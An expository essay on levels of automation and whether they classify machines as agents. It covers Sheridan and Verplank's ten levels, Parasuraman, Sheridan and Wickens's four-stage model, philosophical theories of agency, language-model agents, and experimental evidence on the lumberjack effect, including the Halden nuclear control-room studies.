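# Levels of automation and whether they classify machines as agents

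## What is the difference between a level of automation and agency?

A level of automation is a grade for how a machine and a person share a task, and it rises as the person does less. Engineers have graded undersea vehicles, aircraft cockpits and cars this way, and since 2023 researchers have drawn up similar scales for software built on language models. Agency is the capacity to act in pursuit of goals. Philosophers have argued about it for much longer, and they still disagree about whether it requires intentions, beliefs or desires. People can easily confuse the two because a machine that works without help can look like an agent. Whether its level of automation supports that impression depends on how the terms are defined, and several of them have more than one meaning in the literature.

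### Automation and function allocation

*Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) starts its history of the word with a 1956 definition, "replacement of man by machine or use of machines to control machines". Many others followed, and in 1980 Smith and Dieterly objected that they all depended on the particular system under discussion. In 1991 Billings proposed a general definition, which Gawron reports has been widely accepted since. It defines automation as a process that controls a function or task without human intervention. Taken literally, this leaves nothing between manual and automatic. The definition in *Automation*, a 2003 design standard from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), covers only functions that people formerly carried out. The textbook chapter *Automation* quotes a looser definition, which includes functions that a person could conceivably perform and machines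 that perform them only in part.

The looser wording is useful for discussing levels of automation, so automation here means a machine performing a function that a person did or could do. Each definition above refers to a person, and none refers to how the machine gets its result. The FAA therefore advises designers that an automated system does not have to do a task the way people did to do it well.

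Function allocation is deciding which parts of a task to give to the person and which to the machine. The idea is about as old as the 1956 definition; *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) cites work by Birmingham and Taylor from 1954 and by Chapanis from 1965. The FAA advises designers to automate only what machines do well and to leave to the user any task that requires flexibility in an unpredictable environment. It also advises them to compare several allocations in simulation, since the best split for one task may not suit the system as a whole. *Task partitioning effects* notes, however, that some designers prefer not to hand over any task completely, so that the operator keeps a general picture of the whole operation.

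### Why engineers wanted grades between manual and automatic

The abstract of *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes an earlier practice, long followed, of assigning each task entirely to either the person or the machine. Gawron summarises a 1987 analysis by Wiener, who placed aircraft systems on a continuum according to how much of the monitoring and controlling the computer did. Wiener found high workload and fatigue at the manual end, and boredom, complacency and loss of skill at the automatic end. Automation could also reduce workload when it was already low and increase it when it was already high. The FAA gives the example of an airliner, where an autopilot relieves the crew during the cruise, when they have little to do, while badly designed automation adds to their work around take-off and landing.

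In a 1995 experiment that Gawron also reports, Endsley and Kiris compared five ways of dividing a task between a person and an automated system. In the first, the person decided and acted without help. In the second, the system made suggestions, but the person still decided and acted. In the third, the system decided and acted with the person's agreement. In the fourth, the person could only veto, and in the fifth, the person did nothing. After the automation failed, people gave the highest percentage of correct responses if they had been working manually and the lowest if the system had been fully automated. The experiment tested how well people take over from a machine, so it does not show that the machine did the job badly while it was working.

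Intermediate levels of automation offered a way to keep the operator involved. According to *Level of automation effects*, the hope was that people who still had a part in the task would keep better track of the situation and suffer less from being "out of the loop" when something went wrong. Regulators could also use the levels to write rules. The FAA, for instance, advises that for functions with greater uncertainty and risk, automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred course of action.

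Three schemes have had the most influence. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) sets out ten levels for dividing a decision and its execution between a person and a computer. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and lets each stage have its own level. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (SAE International, 2021), known as J3016, sorts driving features into six levels according to who does the moment-to-moment driving and who must respond when the automation cannot continue.

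### Autonomy

Autonomy here means the extent to which a system operates without a person's involvement. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use the word in nearly the same way, for the capacity to perform actions without external direction or control. In this sense, a high level of automation and a high degree of autonomy are nearly the same thing, described first in terms of the person's role and then the machine's.

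Russell and Norvig use "autonomy" in a different sense. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their standard textbook on artificial intelligence, they call an agent autonomous to the extent that it relies on what it perceives and learns rather than on knowledge its designer built in. Their example of a creature without much autonomy is the dung beetle, which fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest. If somebody takes the ball away on the journey, the beetle carries on and goes through the motions of plugging the nest with nothing. Because the beetle operates with no human involvement, it would score very high on autonomy in the first sense but low in Russell and Norvig's.

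SAE International avoids the word "autonomous". It says that roboticists first used the word for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently, and that its use then broadened until it meant little more than "automated". In law, autonomy means self-governance, and SAE International denies that any automated driving system, however advanced, governs itself, because such systems run on algorithms and obey their users' commands. This claim is about the nature of the machine and applies to all six levels.

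### Two families of accounts of agency

The dominant view in philosophy explains action by what goes on in the agent's mind. It comes from Donald Davidson's work in the 1960s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls it the standard theory. Roughly, an action is intentional if the agent's mental states both cause it and make sense of it from the agent's point of view. Suppose a woman turns on a light because she wants to see and believes the switch will help. Her desire gives her a goal, her belief gives her a means, and together they cause her hand to move. If the light also alerts a burglar, she has alerted the burglar too, but unintentionally. Because her unintentional action depends on the intentional one, the theory treats a being as an agent only if it can act intentionally.

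The mental state has to cause the movement in the right way. In Davidson's example, a climber holding another man on a rope intends to loosen his grip to be rid of the weight and the danger. The intention unnerves him so much that his hand slips open. A suitable mental state has caused a suitable movement, but the climber has not performed an action. Philosophers call this the problem of deviant causal chains, and the Stanford Encyclopedia describes it as the most serious difficulty for the theory.

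Davidson at first held that an intention consists of a belief paired with a desire. Many philosophers now agree with Michael Bratman and others that intentions are a separate kind of state, with distinct roles in long-term planning and in guiding an action once it has begun. On this second view, someone looking for agency in a machine might look for stored plans as well as goals, but both views place agency in the causes of behaviour.

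That leaves open what it takes to have a belief or an intention. Most defenders of the standard theory are realists, who require internal states that really represent the world. Davidson was especially strict, arguing in 1982 that such states require linguistic competence and that only human beings have them. Daniel Dennett was much less strict, holding that it is appropriate to attribute beliefs and desires to something whenever doing so successfully predicts what it will do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, there is no obvious obstacle to counting artificial systems as intentional agents if Dennett is right, but it is far from obvious that they qualify if the realists are right.

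The second family of definitions requires far less. For Russell and Norvig, an agent is anything that one can view as perceiving its surroundings through sensors and acting on them through actuators, the parts that produce effects. Its agent function, a table that pairs every possible history of perceptions with an action, describes it completely from the outside, without reference to what it wants. Their simple example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, which sucks if its current square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square.

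Russell and Norvig acknowledge that a definition this wide covers almost everything. They write that one could regard a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" after perceiving "2 + 2 =", but that this would hardly help anyone understand calculators. They say the notion of an agent is "a tool for analyzing systems", not a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. So on their account, the useful question about a machine is whether treating it as an agent helps with designing or understanding it.

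Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's view is close to this second family, since they do not require an AI agent to have humanlike mental states, but they do require autonomy. They compare seven definitions of an agent from computer science and find autonomy in all of them. This is a generous reading of Russell and Norvig, whose definition mentions only perceiving and acting. The comparison still shows how levels of automation and agency came to overlap. Once autonomy is part of what "agent" means, a grade for how little a person does starts to look like a partial measure of agency.

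The phrase "minimal agency", which belongs to neither family, is one source of confusion. Barandiaran and colleagues introduced it in 2009 for a unified thing that regulates its own exchanges with its environment in line with a goal and sustains itself through metabolism. Bacteria meet this definition without representing anything, but robots and computer programs don't because they have no metabolism to maintain. The definition requires less of a mind than Davidson's does, though in nearly every other respect it is stricter than Russell and Norvig's.

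### Ordered grades and unordered categories

The numbers in a scheme of levels can carry more or less information, depending on the kind of scale. The usual terms for these kinds come from the psychologist Stevens's *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). On a nominal scale, numbers serve only as labels, like those on football players' shirts. Two players could swap numbers before the season and still be identified just as well. On an ordinal scale, a higher number means more of something, such as hardness in Stevens's example of minerals. Swapping two numbers would then misstate the order, but any renumbering that keeps the order is acceptable because the scale doesn't measure the size of the steps.

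An ordinal scale fixes only the order of its grades, so comparisons of averages can depend on how the grades are numbered. Suppose that on a ten-point ordinal scale one cockpit has two functions at grades 2 and 8, and another has two at grades 4 and 5. The first has the higher mean, 5 against 4.5. If we renumber the scale so that 5 becomes 7, 6 becomes 7.3, 7 becomes 7.6, and the rest stay the same, the order is preserved, but the second cockpit now has the higher mean, 5.5 against 5. Stevens did not want to forbid such averages, which psychologists often found fruitful, but he warned that they are in error to the extent that the steps between grades are unequal.

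Levels of automation, as defined at the start of this section, are ordinal, meaning that they rank arrangements by how little the person does. SAE International describes its own levels as "nominal, rather than ordinal", though they run from 0 to 5 and are hard to read as anything but a ranking. "Agent" and "non-agent", however, are two categories. Unless agency itself comes in degrees, anyone who uses a machine's level to classify it as an agent has to choose a cut-off and justify it.

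### Language-model agents

A language-model agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions with software tools to complete a task given in words. Developers surround the model with other software, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call scaffolding, to support reasoning, memory and tool use. The model produces a request, such as to run a search or a piece of code. The scaffolding runs it and returns the result, which the model uses to choose the next step.

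According to Lassiter and Bent's survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), researchers were testing AI agents on web navigation, scientific research, software engineering and customer service by September 2026. The word "agent" still had no standard definition. Lassiter and Bent point out that a system that only calls tools and one that independently pursues an objective through many steps may both be called agents. They prefer the term "agenticness", which varies by degree along five dimensions, including autonomy. Users are also often unsure of their own role. In a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues, described in the survey, some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over, and some hesitated to give an instruction because they could not tell how much the agent would do in response.

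Lassiter and Bent compare two companies' definitions of agents. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". That could almost describe a high level of automation, since a person has a task and does not have to do it. A product could meet this description by following a fixed script. Anthropic's definition concerns how the machine works, and picks out systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Someone who learns that a system has a high level of automation learns that a person has little left to do, but may learn nothing about the machine itself.

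## What did Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels grade?

The oldest of the three schemes comes from Sheridan and Verplank at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They spent fifteen months reviewing how people control underwater vehicles from a distance, with particular attention to the vehicles' arms and sensors. The ten levels appear in one table of their 188-page report, which also covers hardware, programming languages, the performance of human operators and theoretical models of control.

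### Why put a computer on an undersea vehicle?

Brooks and Sheridan's *Superman* (1979) begins with the recovery of a lost hydrogen bomb off Palomares, Spain, in 1966. Searchers found the bomb on a slope at the brink of an undersea canyon, with its parachute drifting in the current. The crewed submersible Alvin became entangled while attaching a marker and had to work itself loose. Its crew then stood back while a remotely controlled vehicle called CURV made the attachments and raised the bomb. Brooks and Sheridan report that the number of remote vehicles in use rose from a handful to more than 50 within a decade.

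These vehicles were teleoperators, machines with sensors and often arms that a person operates from somewhere else. They kept people away from the pressure of deep water, but Brooks and Sheridan estimate that a human diver worked about four times as fast on average. A cable could carry signals quickly, but at great depth its weight and drag hampered the vehicle. Sound needs no cable, but it takes about a second to travel 1,600 metres through water, and a single coarse television picture would take another two seconds to transmit. Someone guiding an arm by hand has to see continuously what the arm is doing. In earlier experiments on remote manipulation in space, delays had made tasks take four or more times as long.

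A computer on the vehicle could respond to the vehicle's own sensors without waiting for instructions from the surface, but nobody knew how to build one that could do the whole job. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) quotes the 1978 report as saying that neither the devices nor "the understanding to build such devices" existed. Sheridan and Verplank therefore looked for arrangements that would bring some of the benefits of autonomy without requiring full autonomy. They also predicted that better computers would increase the need for good interaction between people and machines, since people would lose some functions and face greater demands in others.

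### Supervisory control

Sheridan and Verplank favoured supervisory control. The machine has its own sensors, actuators and computer, and can make decisions and control itself for short periods under restricted conditions. A person monitors it from a distance and occasionally operates it directly or reprograms it.

Brooks and Sheridan compare supervisory control to a supervisor's relationship with a subordinate. The supervisor plans the task, teaches the method, watches and corrects the work, and otherwise trusts the subordinate to do it. Ferrell and Sheridan had proposed the idea in 1967 for deep space, where signals also arrive late. Under direct control, the operator commands every movement of the arm and receives the raw sensor readings. Supervisory control lets the operator send a compact instruction to a remote computer, which works out the details and sends back only what the operator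 needs to supervise.

Brooks built a working example, SUPERMAN, for a master's thesis that Sheridan supervised. It was a laboratory arm that an operator could drive by hand or program with a panel of buttons. One of its programs removed a nut from a bolt.

The operator began by declaring the program "relative", which meant that the computer would keep the recorded positions the same relative to one another but shift them all to fit wherever the hand was when the program started. One program could then work for nuts in any place and at any angle. Next, the operator moved the hand onto a nut, recorded the position and set the grip strength, then turned the hand 180 degrees and recorded that position too. The remaining commands made the arm pull back 300 units, in the direction that would remove the nut, and test the force. A force greater than 100 meant the nut was still on the bolt, and a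 lower force meant it was free.

When the program ran, the computer gripped the nut, turned it, pulled and read the force. If the force was above 100, the computer moved the hand back to its position before the pull, let go and started again from the first grip. If the force was below 100, the program ended with the nut in the hand. The operator could also join this program to another that dropped the nut in a box, and run both by pressing one button. The computer then returned the arm to its starting position and gave control back to the operator.

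The operator could interrupt the program by pressing a stop button or pulling on the manual controls. If the arm ran into something, the computer backed it away to relieve the force, sounded an alarm and waited for the operator to say whether to continue. When an operator who steered with a replica of the arm took over in the middle of a job, the replica and the real arm would usually be in different positions. SUPERMAN kept this difference at the moment of takeover, so that the arm would not jump, and then removed it gradually.

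Brooks and Sheridan tested the system on six jobs typical of undersea work: fetching a tool, putting it back, removing a nut, collecting samples, operating a valve and digging. Even with a clear view and no delay, supervisory control did better than every form of manual control except a replica arm that let the operator feel the forces on the real arm. They had not yet tested delayed signals, but since delay could only make manual control worse, they regarded their conditions as the least favourable for supervisory control.

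In the nut program, the computer repeatedly decided one thing, whether the nut had come free. The operator had already decided that a nut should come off, which nut, and how much force meant it was still attached. Sheridan and Verplank's levels apply to decisions like these one at a time.

### One decision at ten levels

Suppose an operator on a ship wants to raise a lost instrument from the seabed, and the vehicle's arm could grip it by the handle, the frame or a thin bracket. The table applies each level to this choice. The second column paraphrases the short form of the scale, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000.

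| Level | What the computer does | Who finds the grasp points? | Who selects one? | Who starts the grasp? | What does the computer tell the operator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Operator | Operator | Operator | Nothing |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | Computer | Operator | Operator | All three points |
| 3 | Narrows the alternatives to a few | Computer | Operator | Operator | Two of the points |
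| 4 | Suggests one alternative | Computer | Operator | Operator | One recommended point |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Computer | Computer, with the operator's approval | Computer | Its choice, before it acts |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Computer | Computer, unless the operator objects | Computer | Its choice, before it acts |
| 7 | Acts, then has to inform the person | Computer | Computer | Computer | What it did, in every case |
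| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Computer | Computer | Computer | What it did, on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Computer | Computer | Computer | What it did, if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Computer | Computer | Computer | Nothing it has to |

At level 1 the operator studies the camera picture, notices the three places, chooses the handle and starts the grasp. At level 2 the computer lists the handle, the frame and the bracket. At level 3 it leaves out the bracket, and at level 4 it recommends only the handle. The operator still chooses and starts the grasp at all four levels, but in murky water an operator at level 3 may never learn that the bracket was there.

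At level 5 the computer proposes the handle and closes the hand once the operator agrees. At level 6 it announces the handle and closes the hand if the operator doesn't object in time. The two levels can look alike to the operator, who sees the same proposal and can refuse it in both cases. But if the operator is looking at another screen and doesn't respond, the arm grips the instrument only at level 6.

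From level 7 upwards, the operator has no say in the choice. At level 7, the computer grips the handle and then reports that it has done so. At level 8, it reports this only if the operator asks, and at level 9 only if it decides the grasp is worth reporting. At level 10, it ignores the operator.

The ten levels do not cover every possible arrangement. A computer could, for instance, announce that it is about to grip the handle and then grip it immediately, so the operator is warned but has no time to veto the action. Inagaki (2018), in *自動化レベル* ("Levels of automation"), reports that research in 1998 found an important level missing between 6 and 7, and adds it as level 6.5.

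### Authority and the duty to inform

In *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, Cummings (2014) reads the scale as one of "authority allocation", meaning that it sorts systems by who can make the final decision. In her view, it is much less a description of how the person and the computer collaborate. Her reading explains most of the changes between levels 4 and 7, where the operator goes from choosing freely to approving, then to vetoing, and then to having no part in the decision.

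Authority distinguishes the levels less well at the two ends of the scale. The operator makes the final decision at levels 1 through 4, which differ in how much the computer helps to find and narrow the options. The computer already has full authority over the grasp at level 7, and levels 8 and 9 only loosen the requirement that it inform the operator.

The ten levels seem to grade both authority over a decision and, once the computer has all of that authority, what it still has to tell the person. One could reply on Cummings's behalf that information is a form of authority, because an operator who learns about a bad grasp can order the arm to let go. But the report arrives after the grasp, so it gives the operator authority only over what happens next, and the scale grades one decision at a time.

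The scale covers only part of the work that goes into a decision. Inagaki divides human information processing into perceiving, understanding the situation, choosing an action and carrying it out, and says that the levels were designed for the last two. In the example, they do not cover spotting the instrument on the seabed or recognising it as the right one. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens later proposed separate levels for that kind of work, which makes up two of the four stages in their model.

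SUPERMAN shows how one job can involve several levels, whose average would not describe the individual decisions. The operator picks the nut without help, which is level 1. After each pull, the computer decides whether the nut is free and acts on the answer without asking, which looks like level 7 or higher. That level is not a perfect fit, because a marker on the screen shows the operator which command the computer is carrying out, and the operator can stop the arm at any moment.

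### What the short version left out

The original ten levels were set out in a three-page table, although most people know them as a list of single lines. According to Johnson and colleagues, the table had one column describing the interaction and one each for human and computer functions, with arrows between those two. The functions were a small set of verbs, such as requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling the person about it.

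To show how this worked, Johnson and colleagues redraw level 6 with some elements of level 8 added. The person requests options, and the computer gets them. The person asks for a selection, and the computer makes one. The person approves, and the computer starts the action. The person may then ask what happened, and the computer answers. Arrows in their diagram show which function depends on which, so a reader can see the two parties taking turns.

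The short list describes nearly everything from the computer's side. It keeps the person's approval in its fifth line and a veto in its sixth, but omits the requests that set the computer to work. Reading both columns makes it clear that a level is a property of the arrangement between the computer and the person, but a designer using only the list could easily mistake it for a property of the computer.

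Level 1 also changed. In the short version, the computer gives no assistance and the person takes all the decisions and actions, which would fit a diver using a spanner. Other accounts of the scale still include a machine. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) describes the lowest levels as ones where the person does everything until the computer takes over to carry out the decision. In a revised version on PetroWiki, a reference site for petroleum engineers, the person likewise does the whole task "except for actual operation by machine". These accounts fit undersea work better, because an operator on a ship cannot touch the instrument, so a machine has to do the gripping even when the person has made every choice.

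The short version dropped two further qualifications. Sheridan and Verplank noted in a footnote to the original table that other variations were possible, which suggests they saw the ten rows as a selection from a larger range of designs. The table's title also limited it to decision making "for a single elemental decisive step". Johnson and colleagues complain that later researchers went far beyond this scope by applying the levels to all the activity of complex systems. There is a separate dispute about whether the numbers work as a scale even for a single step.

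### Where the task comes from

The missing title matters most at level 10. Without it, "decides everything" could describe a machine that chooses its own projects, but the phrase covers only the decisions within a single step. A computer at level 10 may choose to grip an instrument by the handle rather than the frame, close the hand without warning and ignore an operator who objects, but somebody else has already decided to raise the instrument.

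Johnson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the functions in the original table, where only the person can "request" options and only the computer can "tell". They infer that the person always starts the activity and has an implied obligation to monitor it, though they acknowledge that the model does not state this explicitly. The inference is reasonable, because the table gives the computer no function for proposing a new job, and options must be options for doing something.

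None of the ten levels, in the original or in the short version, depends on who chose the task. The wording of some later versions reflects this. In one on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, the computer at level 2 suggests "many alternative ways to do the task", for a task the person already has.

The person need not be present when the computer acts. An operator might choose the task in the morning and be asleep when the arm reaches the seabed. Someone watching the vehicle at that moment would see a machine working alone, and would have to look at earlier events to find the person who assigned the task.

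Johnson and colleagues separate two senses of autonomy. Self-sufficiency is the ability to operate without outside help, and self-directedness is freedom from outside control. They describe the machine in their redrawn level 6 as fully self-sufficient, since it can get the options, select one and carry it out. It has no self-directedness, because it does all of this at the person's direction and on the person's initiative. Its grade of 6 out of 10 suggests that it is somewhat autonomous, which is wrong in both senses.

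They add that virtually any machine counts as fully autonomous if its task is made small enough. SUPERMAN's nut program could qualify. After the operator pressed the button, the computer gripped, turned, pulled and tested without help, for as many turns as the nut required, and then returned control. It would have done the same with a nut holding something important together, because the operator had given it no way to check whether the nut should come off.

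## What changed when automation was divided into four stages?

A smoke alarm detects a fire without anyone's help and leaves everything else to the people in the building. Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels don't describe it well because they start at the point where someone is already considering what to do. In 2000 Sheridan published a broader model with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens, two psychologists who studied how people work with machines. In this model, each of four kinds of function has its own level of automation, so a system can be highly automatic in one and entirely manual in another.

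### The four stages

Each stage corresponds to a step in how people handle information, and a machine can take over all or part of that step. The table illustrates the stages with examples from an air traffic controller's work.

| Stage | The job | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Detecting and registering data | A radar sweeps the sky, and the controller searches the whole display | The computer shows only the aircraft it considers relevant |
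| Information analysis | Working out what the data mean and what will happen next | The display extends each aircraft's path a little way ahead, and the controller looks for conflicts | The computer combines position, speed and height into one warning that two aircraft will come too close |
| Decision and action selection | Choosing what to do | The computer lists several ways to separate the aircraft | The computer chooses one without consulting the controller |
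| Action implementation | Carrying out the choice | The controller reads each instruction over the radio | The computer sends the instructions itself |

Parasuraman and colleagues used the short version of the ten levels as the scale for the third stage. They described the other three stages more loosely, as a continuum from fully manual to fully automatic.

Automation in the early stages can affect a decision even when a person makes it alone. If a computer highlights urgent aircraft but leaves the others on the display, a controller can still notice one that the computer overlooked. If the computer hides the others, the controller may never see the overlooked aircraft. The controller has full authority over the decision in both cases, and both would get the same grade on the ten-level scale.

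Each stage can be automated to a different degree, so a system gets four ratings instead of one. For example, one hospital's computer might diagnose patients automatically and leave the doctor to choose the treatment, while another's might choose the treatment automatically once the doctor has made the diagnosis. The first hospital has high automation of analysis and low automation of decisions, and the second has the opposite. A doctor who moved between them would need to know which job the computer did, which an overall rating of "medium" wouldn't show.

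### Choosing a level for each stage

Parasuraman and colleagues meant their model to help designers decide what to automate, and how far. The designer chooses a provisional level for each stage, then revises the levels twice, first considering their effects on the operator and then considering how reliable the automation is and how serious its mistakes would be. Effects on the operator come first because automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

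Suppose a designer is planning a program that resolves conflicts between aircraft, and has provisionally let it choose and send new headings by itself. The designer would look at four possible effects on the controller:

- **Mental workload.** The program could save effort, but it could also add to it if the controller has to type in instructions during the busiest traffic.
- **Situation awareness**, meaning the operator's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. People tend to notice changes less when somebody or something else makes them, so a controller might be slow to register the new heading of an aircraft that the program turned.
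- **Complacency.** After the program has been right a thousand times, the controller may stop checking it and miss the occasion when it is wrong.
- **Loss of skill.** A controller who has not resolved a conflict for years may do it badly when the program is out of service.

Any of these might lead the designer to change the level or the stage. For instance, the program could predict conflicts and leave the controller to resolve them.

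In the second revision, the designer asks how often the program would be wrong. An unreliable program is unlikely to reduce anyone's workload for long, because people stop trusting it. The designer also considers how likely each error is and how much harm it would do. High automation of decisions is easier to defend when errors do little harm, or when an emergency develops too fast for a person to respond.

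For air traffic control, Parasuraman and colleagues recommended high automation of information acquisition and analysis, provided that it was reliable, but high automation of decisions only where the risk was low. Where a mistake could cause a collision, they said the computer should at most suggest one option, which is level 4 of the ten. They advised that if a designer exceeded that level in a risky situation, the controller should still perform part of the action, to have a last chance to intervene.

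The procedure puts the considerations in order but gives no formula for weighing one against another. To decide whether a lighter workload is worth some loss of awareness, a designer needs experimental data on how much each is likely to change at a given level of automation.

### Endsley and Kaber's ten arrangements

A year earlier, in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Mica Endsley and David Kaber had divided work into four functions: monitoring displays, generating options, selecting an option and implementing it. Monitoring roughly covers the acquisition and analysis stages of Parasuraman and colleagues, and generating and selecting options together make up their third stage.

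Endsley and Kaber assigned each function to the person, the computer or both. They picked ten of the 81 possible combinations and ranked them from manual control to full automation. In the fifth, "decision support", the person and the computer both generate options, the person selects one and the computer carries it out. In the seventh, "rigid system", only the computer generates options, and the person has to select from its list. Moving up the ranking can return a function to the person. The person and the computer share the selection in the sixth combination, but the person alone selects in the seventh.

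Endsley and Kaber then tested the arrangements on thirty people, who performed a simulated control task at various levels of automation. The automation failed several times, which let the researchers measure both people's normal performance and their recovery from failures.

Automating the implementation of decisions helped performance most, but only while the automation worked. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well. Automating the selection of options reduced workload and improved situation awareness, but barely improved performance. People did significantly worse when they and the computer generated options together than when either generated them alone.

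These results support dividing automation by function, because the effect on people depended on which job the computer took over. They are also evidence against the idea that sharing a job with the computer is a safe compromise between doing it by hand and handing it over. But the experiment used only one task and thirty people, so it could not show whether the same would happen in a cockpit or a control room.

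### What a higher degree of automation predicts

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues look back on a meta-analysis that three of them published with Huiyang Li in 2014. It combined 18 experiments to test what they call the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. They expected more automation to improve performance and reduce workload while the automation worked, and to leave people less aware of the situation and less able to cope when it failed.

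To compare experiments on different systems, they ranked the systems by what they called the degree of automation. One system had a higher degree than another if it automated the same stage at a higher level, a later stage at the same level, or a later stage at a higher level. A system with a higher level at an earlier stage could not be ranked against one with a lower level at a later stage, because nobody knows how many steps of analysis equal one step of decision-making. None of the 18 experiments contained such a comparison.

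Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and then by each outcome, treating conditions that did not differ significantly as tied. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the orders match completely, −1 if they are opposite and 0 if they are unrelated. The table gives the averages across experiments.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
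|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as rated by the operators | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All four averages went in the expected direction, and the benefit to normal performance was the clearest. The result for awareness barely reached statistical significance, the result for workload fell just short, and both varied considerably between experiments. Workload fell with more automation in six experiments, rose in two and showed no relation in four. One of the two increases was in Endsley and Kaber's experiment, which is hard to reconcile with their own finding that automating selection reduced workload.

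The correlations also don't measure the size of an effect. If each step up in automation made people faster by a statistically significant amount, tau would be 1 whether that amount was a tenth of a second or a minute.

The trade-off looked sharper in the six experiments that compared automated analysis with automated choice of action. There the correlation was 0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. One explanation is that people lose familiarity with the situation once the computer chooses actions for them. But the −0.90 appears to come from only two of the six experiments, because the other four did not measure performance after a failure.

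The meta-analysis found no safe intermediate level of automation, since each increase seemed to add some risk when the automation failed. Engineers had hoped that intermediate levels would keep operators involved with little loss of performance. The meta-analysis recommended that people who may have to take over keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions.

### Professionals in a nuclear control room

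In 14 of the 18 experiments, the participants were students, many of whom had learned their task only hours earlier. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning looked separately at the other four, whose participants included pilots, air traffic controllers and military personnel. Normal performance was better with more automation in one of these experiments, worse in another and not significantly different in the other two. Three of the four measured situation awareness, and none showed an effect on it.

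Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that little evidence supported applying the predictions to complex work. The four experiments are also weak evidence against the predictions. One had only six participants and another had three in each condition, so real effects could easily have gone undetected. The meta-analysis would have recorded any undetected effects as zero.

Wickens (2017) was more optimistic about the model, arguing in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that simplifying it in some ways and elaborating it in others could answer some of the doubts about its use in design.

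Jamieson and Skraaning had their own data from the Halden Reactor Project, a Norwegian research programme with full-scale simulators of nuclear control rooms. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they reanalysed four studies, including one from 1998 in which experts had classified six realistic scenarios by how automated they were. They tried to reproduce the experts' classification from records of which automatic devices had been active, for how long, and how often operators had stepped in. They could justify almost any classification, depending on the formula they used. The degree of automation in a working plant seems hard to separate from the events that trigger the automation.

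In another of the four studies, from 2002, participants followed operating procedures with different amounts of help from a computer. Automated procedures made normal work more efficient, as the lumberjack effect predicts, but made no difference to workload, awareness or performance after a failure. Jamieson and Skraaning list the participants as licensed operators in their summary table, but say elsewhere that most were engineers. The participants also worked alone instead of in crews, so the test was less realistic than it might seem from the use of a simulator.

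The most disputed experiment also took place in 2002, and *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reported it in full. Eight licensed crews worked through four scenarios, each with a different degree of automation in the procedure system. In every scenario the crew tested the plant's pressure relief system, and one valve stuck open. The crew was supposed to close a second valve to block it. Another disturbance followed, and then an automatic reactor shutdown, during which the stuck valve caused trouble again.

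Greater automation made no significant difference to response times, task performance or workload. Situation awareness improved as automation increased, contrary to the prediction. However, operators reported that they cooperated less well with the automation and found it harder to stay in the loop at higher degrees of automation.

Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, mainly because the valve had failed, not the procedure system. A computer that helps people manage faults might well help more when it is more automated, as long as it keeps working. This is a serious objection to the comparison with earlier experiments, in which the automation itself usually broke down. The objection is weaker for real plants, where automation is often disrupted because something it depends on has failed. The stuck valve stopped the procedure system from moving to its next step, so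 the crew had to deal with interrupted automation as well as a faulty valve.

Wickens and colleagues also criticised the measure of awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important readings such as pressures and temperatures had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. But an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. An experienced operator might also do well by relying on general knowledge of the plant, or by working out what had mattered after the scenario ended. The surprising improvement in awareness is therefore the least secure of the results.

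The missing effect on performance is harder to dismiss. Wickens and colleagues suspected that eight crews were too few to reveal one. In their response, *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning added data from two more scenarios, which gave the analysis a 94 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size they were looking for. They still found no effect on response time or task performance. But a smaller effect could have gone undetected, and the study didn't measure performance in normal conditions to compare with performance after the failure.

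Another weakness of the design was that every crew met a stuck valve in all four scenarios. A crew that had seen one was unlikely to be surprised in the same way again, and the lumberjack effect depends partly on surprise. But the crews did not simply learn the answer and repeat it, since they varied widely in how soon they closed the second valve, and some never solved the problem.

The operators' own reports are the best evidence for the lumberjack effect in this experiment. Jamieson and Skraaning gave them little weight because performance had not suffered. But an operator may feel out of touch and still cope, perhaps by working harder. That feeling could be an early warning of trouble in a worse emergency, or it could reflect dislike of an unfamiliar system.

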